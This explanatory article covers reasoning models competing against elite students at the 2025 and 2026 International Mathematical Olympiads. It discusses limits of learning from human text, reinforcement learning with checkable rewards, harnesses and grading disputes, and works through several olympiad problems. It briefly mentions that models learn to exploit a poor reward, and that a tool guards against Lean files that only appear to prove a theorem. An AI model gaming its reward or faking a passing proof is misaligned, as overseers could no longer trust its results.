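# Reasoning models against elite human contestants in mathematics and programming

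## What it would mean for a model to write better than its human sources

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and most of what it can do comes from text that people wrote. Since 2025, language models trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, have matched and then beaten the best human contestants at several leading contests in mathematics and programming. The contests are the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students, its programming counterpart the International Olympiad in Informatics, the ICPC World Finals for university teams, and the top events on two competitive-programming websites, Codeforces and AtCoder. These results bear on the older question of whether a system that learned from human writing can do better than the people who wrote it, though the answer depends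 largely on which of those people one means.

### Learning from human text

Developers build a language model in stages, beginning with pretraining. They gather an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give slightly more probability to the token that came next. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

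Correctness plays no direct part in this. An example is the contest problem of finding the sum of the real solutions of √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version, with a constant a > 1 in place of the 3. Squaring twice to remove the roots gives x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, which has four real solutions that add up to 0, so a careless student would answer 0. But squaring can introduce false solutions. A square root is never negative, so neither x nor 3 − x², which must equal √(3 + x), can be negative. Of the four candidates (−2, about −1.30, 1 and about 2.30), only 1 meets both conditions, so the correct answer is 1.

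Suppose, as an invented example, that the web has 100 posted solutions to this problem, and that 70 of them give the answer 0 because their authors forgot to check. A perfect predictor of that text would answer 0 seven times in ten. A model that always gave the correct answer, 1, would be better at mathematics but worse at predicting the text, which is the task it was given in pretraining.

### The argument for a human-level limit

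*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a small-scale version of this situation. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short encyclopedia articles from an imaginary committee of authors. A third of them believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first group, 33% the second, and 36% only the third, roughly matching the groups' true proportions. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed that state in advance to match the first group, the network produced that group's kind of propositions 89% of the time. So a pretrained model writes like its average author by default, but a prompt that resembles expert work can draw out more expert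 writing if the training data includes experts' work.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the limit into a short proof. Let k experts answer questions, and let the training data mix their answers in equal shares. If expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x), a perfect predictor gives it with probability

f(y|x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)].

If each answer receives a mark, the predictor's expected mark is the average of the experts' expected marks, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In the invented example, the predictor scores 0.3 on the equation, while each of the 30 careful authors scores 1.

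Real models have behaved much like this. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming model Codex, prints eight of its attempts at a function that tests for prime numbers. Three are correct. Most of the failures use a familiar loop that wrongly counts 1 as prime, and one is only a placeholder comment saying the function will be written later, which programmers also post. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could otherwise produce, and the gap was wider in larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the natural explanation that buggy code in the training text tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model can imitate the text more accurately by predicting bugs.

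The pattern persists in newer models, at least in small ones with open weights. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, gave several such models the code leading up to a known one-line bug. The models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix, and even more often if the buggy version had been in their training data. But two measures based on token probabilities favoured the fix throughout. The models seem to have contained some information about which line was correct that did not reach their ordinary output.

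The proof covers only a model that answers in proportion to its probabilities. Software can also pick the most probable answer nearly every time, a setting called low temperature, which works like a majority vote among the model's human sources. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games between players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at very low temperature both models played at about 1500. A third model, trained on games up to 1500, did not surpass its sources, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hundred experts who each had only 20% of the facts right. A model that learned from all of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The paper also describes two other ways a model can surpass individual experts. It can follow the experts who write most about a topic,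 provided they are also the ones who understand it, or it can combine facts that no single expert knew together.

A model can outperform each of its sources through imitation alone, but majority voting works only if the authors make different mistakes. In the equation example, 70 of the 100 authors made the same mistake, so a majority vote always gives their wrong answer, 0, and the model's score falls from 0.3 to zero.

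### Yudkowsky's reply

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay on a hypothetical future model in OpenAI's GPT series, argues that predicting internet text can require superhuman ability, because some of that text records things humans did not cause. For example, it includes games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program of superhuman strength, and predicting those moves as well as possible requires playing as well as Stockfish. The essay is responding to a more informal version of the limit that circulated widely in the early 2020s. According to that version, a model only needs to simulate humans to predict human text. Humans cannot prove the really hard theorems, so the text contains no proofs of them, and nothing in training pushes the model to find them.

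Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues more generally in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can demand more skill than writing it. If a text gives the product of two large primes followed by the primes themselves, its writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it. Scientists copy the results section of a paper from their experiment, whereas a model would have to foresee how the experiment came out. An essay may have taken its author days of revision, yet the model gets a small, fixed amount of computation for each token. To show how the argument applies to errors, Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes that person's mistakes. She has to foresee the mistakes but need not be prone to them herself.

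This argument refutes the claim that human authorship by itself imposes a ceiling, but it shows less about actual models than it may seem to. Readers who replied to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that we can infer little from what a perfect predictor would need about what a network of realistic size, with realistic data, will achieve. For example, nobody expects such a network to learn to factor large numbers by reading text. Another reply presents AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that once a model's own text contains a slip, the model continues as if a person had written it, and the errors compound.

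A pretrained model could contain everything needed to solve an equation and still give the wrong answer, 0, seven times in ten, because it is trained to predict what people write and that is how often they write 0. To get the better answer, developers have to change what training rewards.

### Rewarding correct answers

One established next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good examples, such as worked solutions. This moves the model's output away from that of the average author and towards the examples, but it is still imitation, and Guo and colleagues argue that it caps performance at the level of the human examples. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on text from another, usually stronger, model. The limit then depends on that other model, and if it has surpassed its human sources through some other method, the model trained on its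 text may surpass them too.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is such a route. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. Developers give the model a problem with an answer they can check, and the model writes out an attempt. A simple program compares the final answer with the key and awards 10 points if they match and 0 if they do not. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of working that earned points, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Tulu 3* used roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions whose completion a program could check. For programming problems, the checker runs the code on test cases, and for formal mathematics, it verifies each step of the proof.

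Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the equation, and 11 of them end in 0. Those 11 get no reward, while the five that end in 1 get the full reward, so it no longer matters how many people on the web answered 0. The model comes to check candidate solutions more often because attempts that include the check tend to be rewarded. However, a lucky guess of 1 gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

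Guo and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried a nearly pure form of this. They took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct final answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer during training and came to include checks and alternative approaches that nobody had explicitly taught it. In one printed excerpt, on the general form of the equation above, the model squares both sides twice, writes "Wait, wait", and starts the problem again. A reasoning model is one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers, usually after training of this kind.

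In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) expect this approach to take systems well beyond human data. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human text good enough to improve a strong model, and that new theorems are by definition missing from it. They add that a system that learns from human approval cannot discover a strategy its judges fail to appreciate. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and correcting it would have taken experiments, not more text. They conclude that rewards should come from consequences in the world. Their main mathematical example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and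 generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

The argument is strongest where a reliable checker exists, and contest problems are close to the ideal case. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered board games and video games but did not extend to open-ended problems. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward for a task like writing is hard to construct, and that models learn to exploit a poor one. The method also starts from a pretrained model, and researchers dispute how much it adds to the abilities that model already has.

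### Typical author, best contestant, best author

"Better than humans" can mean better than any one of at least three kinds of writer. The typical author is the average writer of the relevant text on the web, such as posted solutions to contest problems. The best contestant is the strongest person or team in a given contest, working under its time limit. The best author is the strongest human expert with no time limit, free to revise and consult sources.

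A system that squares the equation twice, finds all four candidates, tests each and reports 1 has done better than the typical author of the invented hundred solutions. If it finished in time, it has also tied with the best contestant, who can get no more than full marks. The best author might instead argue that as x increases from zero, the left side of the equation falls and the right side rises, so the two sides can be equal at most once, and x = 1 works. This argument avoids the fourth-degree equation. It also shows that there is exactly one solution for every a > 1, because the left side starts out larger than the right and has dropped to zero by x = a² − a. The system's solution is worse than this one, but both would get full marks if graded against an answer key.

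### Test-time compute and the harness

A model's performance also depends on its test-time compute, the amount of computation it uses to solve a problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use it: extending a single line of working, generating many complete answers, and searching through partial solutions. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), repeated sampling of complete answers is the most common form. However, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) points to findings that longer chains of working often reduce accuracy.

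Making many attempts is of little use without a way to choose among them. The harness, the software around a model, runs the attempts, tests them and decides which to submit. The simplest harness takes a vote and submits the most common answer. When DeepSeek's researchers did this with 16 answers to each AIME problem, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with no change to the model. Voting would not help the invented model that answers 0 seven times in ten, because voting favors the answer the model already gives most often. In programming, a harness can do better than voting by running each candidate program on sample inputs and discarding those that fail. A contest score therefore depends on the harness and the computing budget as well as the model.

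### Why contests serve as evidence

The AIME result could partly reflect contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, because the 2024 problems and their solutions were public. Setters of a major contest write new problems and keep them secret until the day, so contamination is largely ruled out for a system that competes at the same time as the humans. Marking is also strict. Programs have to pass tests the contestants cannot see, and experts at the mathematical olympiad grade full proofs, so a lucky final answer earns few marks.

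Contests also record human scores. DeepSeek's researchers compared their model with the average AIME participant, who is much stronger than the typical author of mathematics on the web but far weaker than the best contestant. When a contest publishes every contestant's result, a model can be compared with the winning person or team.

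## The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad: gold, but below the best students

Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They must be under 20 and not yet at university. They work alone on six proof problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day to solve three. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

*IMO 2024 and 2025*, by Evan Chen (writing as vEnhance, 2025), a US team coach who helped grade both contests, describes the marking. The graders, known as coordinators, try the problem themselves and then write a scheme that gives points for particular kinds of partial progress. They read the students' papers overnight and agree on each mark in a meeting with the student's team leader, who makes the best honest case for the student. About half of the contestants win a medal.

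Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems in 2024 and scored 28, a silver-level result one point short of gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts had to translate the problems into machine-checkable languages such as Lean, and that the systems then took two to three days.

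### Two scores of 35

In July 2025 both DeepMind and OpenAI announced a score of 35, exactly the threshold for gold. Each company used an unreleased language model that read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The models worked within the students' time limit, without internet access or software tools. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6.

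DeepMind's model was a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel and can combine them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart report that DeepMind trained it further with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other many-step problems, and gave it a collection of good solutions to consult and some general tips on olympiad problems. OpenAI disclosed less about its system, which its researcher Alexander Wei called an experimental reasoning model in the announcement copied in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and said that the work had gone beyond rewards that a program can check. Going beyond such rewards would matter for training because no simple program can mark a proof of several pages in ordinary language.

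The two companies' proofs were also graded differently. IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs and, according to the company, used the same criteria as for the students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Three former IMO medallists marked each of OpenAI's proofs independently and then had to agree unanimously on the score. They did not have the official marking schemes, which are confidential. Three weeks earlier, Joseph Myers had warned in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that a proper comparison with human scores needed the same schemes and that developers should already have been talking to the organisers.

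Some people doubt even the official grading. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Marking proofs this way skips the discussion among coordinators that keeps students' marks consistent. The coordinator also says that no formal rules governed AI participation, so a company could choose not to publish a bad result, whereas the IMO publishes every student's score, even a zero.

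These objections matter most for incomplete proofs, where a grader has to decide how many points to deduct for a gap. Both companies published their solutions, and one reader in the discussion below the coordinator's post went through problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks on each. It is harder to know how the systems arrived at their proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, the computing power used or whether humans had helped. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former gold medallist, objected to any comparison of results obtained under such different conditions.

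OpenAI and DeepMind also disagreed about how long the IMO had asked AI companies to wait before announcing results. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI published on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and DeepMind on the following Monday, and that only DeepMind had officially entered. The blogger Simon Willison quotes both sides in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the IMO board had asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. He also said that OpenAI had earlier turned down an invitation to a version of the contest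 in Lean, and that nobody had offered it one in ordinary language. Both accounts could be true if the longer wait applied only to companies in the official process.

### What public models could do

The models that anyone could use in July 2025 did much worse. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that avoids contamination by testing models on new contests as soon as the problems appear. Each model made four attempts at every IMO problem. Two experts independently marked each anonymised proof, using a scheme they had written to resemble the official one.

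*AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) records that MathArena's verdict in July 2025 was "Not Even Bronze". The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, or about 13 points, when bronze required 19. The students averaged nearly 44%. The paper by Balunovic and colleagues, which also covers models released after the contest, reports that the best scores were slightly under 40%.

Even those 13 points depended on choosing from many candidate proofs. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), each of the four attempts was the winner of a knockout tournament in which the model compared 32 proofs in pairs. With this help, Gemini solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. Riehl writes that no public model produced a completely correct solution, but Epoch AI and Chen report successes on problem 3.

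A more elaborate harness apparently did much better with the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) noticed that Gemini nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 tokens of working before finishing a problem, so they split the work into stages. The model wrote a draft and then improved it with a fresh token allowance. Next, under different instructions, it graded the proof strictly, listing every error and gap. It then revised the proof, and the cycle repeated until the proof passed five checks in a row. Huang and Yang ran the procedure repeatedly and obtained proofs of problems 1 to 5.

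The researchers first gave the model hints on two of these problems, suggesting induction for problem 1 and coordinates for problem 2. They later obtained solutions without the hints, though this took more attempts. No official grader marked the solutions, so they are weaker evidence than DeepMind's result. They do suggest that much of the gap between 13 and 35 points came from how long a model could work and how well it checked its own work.

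### Five accessible problems

It also helped that problems 1 to 5 were unusually easy for an IMO. Chen, who keeps difficulty ratings for olympiad problems, rated them 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and problem 6 at 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". Epoch AI found only one other contest since 2000 with five problems at 25 or below. Chen was a coordinator for problem 3 and had a full solution within an hour. Normally, Chen feels lucky to solve a problem in that position in four and a half hours.

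Problem 1 gives a sense of the proofs. It concerns the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, which form a triangle with n points along each side. If n different lines cover all these points, how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle? The main step in Chen (2025), *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, is to count the 3(n − 1) points on the triangle's edge. A line that does not run along a side meets at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. That is too few once n is 4 or more, so at least one line must run along a side. That line is not sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem for a triangle one size smaller. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where a check by hand gives 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines.

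Chen reduces the problem to n = 3 in one sentence. Epoch AI notes that both companies' models took paragraphs of algebra to do this, and suspects that they could not recognize at a glance that the smaller triangle has the same shape. OpenAI's proofs were also written in short fragments that read more like rough notes than finished text. However, the reader who checked problem 1 found OpenAI's approach very human, and DeepMind's less intuitive but neater.

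Epoch AI concludes that the five solutions revealed little new ability. An earlier version of Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The models became more reliable, since each submitted one proof per problem and five of the proofs were complete.

### Problem 6

In Problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles, without overlaps, on a grid of 2025 by 2025 unit squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Contestants had to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

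The obvious approach, leaving the squares on a diagonal empty, does not give the minimum number of tiles. With this approach, each row needs one strip to the left of its empty square and one to the right, except the first and last rows, which need only one strip each. An n by n grid therefore takes 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for n = 2025. Fewer tiles are enough even for a 4 by 4 grid, as the drawing below shows. Dots mark empty squares and each letter stands for one tile.

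```
Diagonal: 6 tiles          Pinwheel: 5 tiles

  .  A  A  A                 A  .  B  B
  B  .  C  C                 A  C  C  .
  D  D  .  E                 .  C  C  D
  F  F  F  .                 E  E  .  D
```

In the second layout, four small tiles form a pinwheel around a central 2-by-2 block. The saving comes from that block, which covers parts of two rows.

The pattern extends to any grid whose side is a perfect square, n = k². Number the rows and columns from 0, write each row number as ka + b with a and b between 0 and k − 1, and leave the square in column kb + (k − 1 − a) empty. With k = 2 this gives the pinwheel. In general, the rest of the grid splits into (k − 1)² square blocks of side k and 4(k − 1) smaller rectangles around the edge. The total is

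(k − 1)² + 4(k − 1) = k² + 2k − 3 = n + 2√n − 3.

Since 2025 is 45², there are 1,936 large blocks and 176 edge pieces. The total of 2,112 tiles is slightly more than half the obvious number. Chen gives the same formula, rounded up, for grids whose side length is not a perfect square.

A solution must also prove that no layout can use fewer tiles. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres helps explain the 2√n. Listing the column of the empty square in each row, from top to bottom, gives 1, 2, 3, 4 for the diagonal and 2, 4, 1, 3 for the pinwheel. Let p and q be the lengths of the longest increasing and longest decreasing sequences that can be left after deleting zero or more entries from such a list. By the theorem, pq is at least n, so p + q is at least 2√n. The diagonal has p = n and q = 1, for a sum of n + 1, while the pinwheel has p = q = √n, which gives the smallest possible sum. In both layouts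 the number of tiles is n + p + q − 3. Turning this observation into a proof for every tiling is very different from the "just do what's obvious" style that Epoch AI saw in the other five problems.

Willison reports that 6 of the 630 students earned all seven points on problem 6, and only 55 others scored anything. Qiao Zhang, a 17-year-old gold medallist, says in The Week's *Deep thoughts* that it would have been a bit scary if AI models could do anything on this problem.

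Neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's model solved Problem 6, whose answer is 2,112. According to Wei, OpenAI's model produced no solution and recognised that it did not have one. Whitwam (2025), in *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, reports that DeepMind's model started from a false hypothesis, according to Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician who worked on the project. The article gives the hypothesis as an answer of at least 10, but that is true of 2,112, so the account probably omits or changes a detail.

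The failure of the public model is better documented. In Huang and Yang's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the obvious answer, 4,048, and offered a proof that no smaller number was possible. The proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the empty squares in its rows. The central block of the pinwheel is a counterexample, because it is to the left of the empty square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third. Epoch AI infers that no language model found 2,112, because MathArena gave a point for a layout with the right number of tiles and no model received it.

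### Where 35 points ranked

The IMO's *Results* lists 630 contestants from 110 countries and 72 gold medals in 2025, five more than the 67 that Axios reported that July. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for one country puts a score of 35 in joint 27th place, so 26 students scored higher than the two AI systems, which each scored 35. The table for another country puts 36 points in joint 12th place, so 15 of those 26 students were ahead by one point and 11 by more. Five students had perfect scores, according to news reports such as NDTV (2025).

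Another 46 students tied with the systems on exactly 35, because no problem had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50. By Chen's account, nearly everyone from 9th to 90th place had essentially solved five problems. The score therefore cannot show whether the systems were close to the students who solved problem 6 or far behind them.

The other 558 contestants scored less than 35. They had earned places on their national teams, so they were already much better at olympiad proofs than the typical author of mathematics on the web. Both systems easily surpassed that typical author, but not the best contestants, who solved a problem that neither system could. AI systems earned full marks at the next olympiad.

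## The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: full marks

The next olympiad was held in Shanghai in July 2026. The Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) records that it was the largest so far, with 666 students on 117 teams. Seven students earned all 42 points, including two Americans, Liam Reddy, 16, and Alexander Wang, 18. This time, several AI systems also earned all 42.

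### The official entries

Google DeepMind (2025) was among the first developers whose results IMO coordinators graded and certified. In 2026 two Chinese companies were the first to announce scores, and both scores were perfect. Huawei used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, used a language model called dots-note-3.0.

GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report, describes the rules. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to return their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu says that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions. Marking by the organisers removes one of the main complaints about 2025, when OpenAI chose its own graders. It does not make the conditions equal, and the report neither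 gives the length of the deadline nor mentions a limit on computing power. The rule against human help also does not by itself give the organisers a way to check compliance, which they lacked in 2025.

Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, writes that Xiaohongshu earned full marks with dots-note-3.0, which was still in beta and was the lightest of three models in its family. The company promised to release it openly "in the near future". Outsiders could then test it on the same problems, although solutions would be widely available online by then.

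OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had each scored 35 the year before, appear not to have entered officially in 2026. By then, both were reporting results on harder problems. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that Gemini Deep Think had scored up to 90% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level proof problems, and that the score rose with test-time compute. The company said the same trend continued on PhD-level exercises. That summer, OpenAI's announcement in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, described by Willison (2026), concerned research problems that mathematicians had long been unable to solve.

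### One easy problem and two hard ones

Problem 1 starts with 2026 whole numbers greater than 1 on a blackboard. In each move, Confucius chooses two numbers on the board, m and n, both greater than 1. He replaces them with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n), where lcm is the least common multiple. Contestants had to prove that the moves always end, leaving exactly one number M greater than 1, and that M does not depend on his choices.

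Suppose the board holds only 12 and 18. Their greatest common divisor is 6 and their least common multiple is 36, so the new numbers are 6 and 36/6 = 6. The next move turns 6 and 6 into 6 and 6/6 = 1. Only one number greater than 1 remains, so the game ends with M = 6.

The game has to end because there are two kinds of move, and each can happen only finitely many times. If m and n have a common factor greater than 1, the product of all the numbers falls. Otherwise, the product stays the same but a new 1 appears, which is permanent because Confucius may not choose a 1. The two new numbers always multiply to lcm(m, n), which is greater than 1, so at least one number greater than 1 remains after every move.

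It would be natural to guess from the example that M is the greatest common divisor of the starting numbers. But 4 and 8 become 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, so M is 2 and the guess fails. The solution that Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives is to follow one prime at a time. Since 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3², the exponents change like this:

| Numbers on the board | Exponents of 2 | Exponents of 3 |
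|---|---|---|
| 12, 18 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 6, 6 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 6, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

If a prime has exponents x and y in the two chosen numbers, with x no larger than y, it has exponents x and y − x in the new ones. Any whole number that divides both x and y also divides both x and y − x, and vice versa, so the greatest common divisor of all the prime's exponents on the board never changes. At the end, every number except M is 1 and has exponent 0, so the prime's exponent in M equals this divisor. For 12 and 18, the divisor is 1 for both primes, so M = 2 × 3. For 4 and 8, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 3, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so M = 2. Chen describes the game as "a 2026-number Euclidean algorithm", after the ancient method of finding a greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction.

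The median student earned all seven points on this problem and none on problems 3 and 6, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, an account of a test by a company that makes an AI coding tool. Problem 6 is easy to try out and hard to prove. It concerns a sequence in which each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor with every earlier term. Starting from 15, the sequence runs

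15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 54, 60, …

and after every eight terms the same pattern returns, shifted up by 30. Contestants had to prove that some such repetition occurs whatever the first term is.

In problem 3, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu divide a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns claiming pieces, with Liu going first. The most Liu can guarantee himself is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which he does by marking off lengths in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. With one mark each, for example, Liu marks the stick a third of the way along and gets at least two thirds of it.

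A complete solution must also show that Xiang can always limit Liu to this amount. Chen records a common mistake, which is to have Xiang repeatedly take the two longest pieces and either halve the longest or cut from it a length equal to the second longest. Chen gives a stick in five pieces, with lengths 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09, on which every such strategy fails. Someone who only read the argument and tried it on a few simple sticks could easily miss the flaw.

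### Proofs checked by a program

AxiomProver, a system built by the start-up Axiom Math, also scored 42 on the 2026 paper. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify mathematics. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers enter a problem in ordinary language, AxiomProver translates it into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step.

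Lean's checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and what the proof has already established. It would reject a proof built on the faulty strategy for problem 3, because the claim that the strategy always works is false. A proof that passes has no gaps, so graders don't have to decide on partial credit and nobody has to trust their patience or expertise.

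A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. For example, if a translation of problem 1 fixed the order of the moves, the system could give a correct proof of a much easier problem. The risk is greater when the system writes its own translation, though olympiad problems are short enough for an expert to compare the two versions. Lean's proof check also doesn't show how long the system took, how much computing it used or whether anyone helped it.

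Axiom Math gave more of this information for an earlier contest, the Putnam, a twelve-problem exam for university students in the United States and Canada. *AxiomProver Solves All Problems at Putnam 2025* (2026) reports that an official proctor gave the company the problems at the start of each session on 6 December 2025. AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve before the exam ended and the other four over the following days.

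Axiom Math's published files, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, show how much work each proof took. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, and its proof is 652 lines long. The third took 165 minutes and 8 million tokens, and its proof is 1,333 lines long, divided into 78 smaller theorems. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Zhao (2026) notes Axiom Math's claim that the files also passed SafeVerify, a tool that guards against Lean files that only appear to prove a theorem.

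### Public models on the same paper

In July 2025, the best public model scored about 13 out of 42 points. A year later, several public models scored at or near 42, but developers and outsiders ran these tests without the IMO's graders.

Anthropic's account of how it tested Claude Opus 5 is the most detailed. The model had no tools and no harness. It wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, with a limit of 256,000 output tokens. One attempt ran out of tokens, and the researchers repeated it with the model set to think less. Three other models, two of them also made by Anthropic, marked each solution. They used a marking scheme that a model had written and the researchers had compared with public solutions. A solution counted only if all three markers accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave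 each the full seven points.

The human marking matters because models can judge proofs poorly, and models from one company may miss the same errors. Choosing the solutions in advance prevented the researchers from showing the experts only the best ones.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, according to GMA Network. They were Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math. Das announced that all four had scored 42, and concluded that AI "has officially moved well past IMO math". GMA Network does not say who marked the proofs or how many attempts each model had.

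Cline tested eight models, including Kimi K3, and got more varied scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 42, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost a point on problem 3, and Kimi K3 scored 35 after losing points on problems 2 and 6. Two models marked the anonymized proofs, and a third settled their disagreements. The seven-point difference between Kimi K3's two results may be due to the software, the marking or chance.

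Cline's scores are also generous because the company gave every model several attempts and kept the best result on each problem, while a student hands in one paper. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four tries. Scored this way, a small open model called DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30 points, enough for gold. Its best run cost 12 cents, about 1/140 as much as Claude Fable 5's. That excludes the other attempts, but even many times that amount would be little for a score that fewer than one in ten students usually reach.

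### What a tie can show

A score of 42 puts a system level with the seven best students in Shanghai and ahead of the other 659. Relative to the best contestants, this is a clear advance on 2025, when 26 students scored higher than the leading systems. But because 42 is the maximum score, the result cannot show whether the system is better or worse than those seven students, a limitation known as the ceiling effect.

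All eight models in Cline's test earned seven points on Problem 1, from GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 42 overall, down to a small model called Qwen 3.6, which scored 16. Only the harder problems revealed the difference between them. Similarly, the exam as a whole can't distinguish among the systems that scored 42. Some might have solved much harder problems, while others might have been at their limit, and the same is true of the seven students.

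The significance of full marks also depends on how hard the paper was. The 2026 paper seems to have been harder overall than the 2025 paper, from which Epoch AI thought observers had learned little. The gold threshold fell from 35 to 29, and since the IMO gives gold medals to roughly a twelfth of contestants each year, a lower threshold usually means that strong students found the problems harder. Full marks in 2026 required more than reliability on five accessible problems.

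Repeated success is stronger evidence of a high success rate than one perfect paper. A model with a 90% chance of writing a complete proof at each attempt, whatever the problem, would have a 53% chance of a perfect six-problem paper but only an 8% chance of getting 24 proofs out of 24. Claude Opus 5's record therefore suggests that its success rate on problems of this kind is above 90%, provided the three models marked correctly. Models from several companies got full marks, so one lucky run or one company's training data is unlikely to explain the result.

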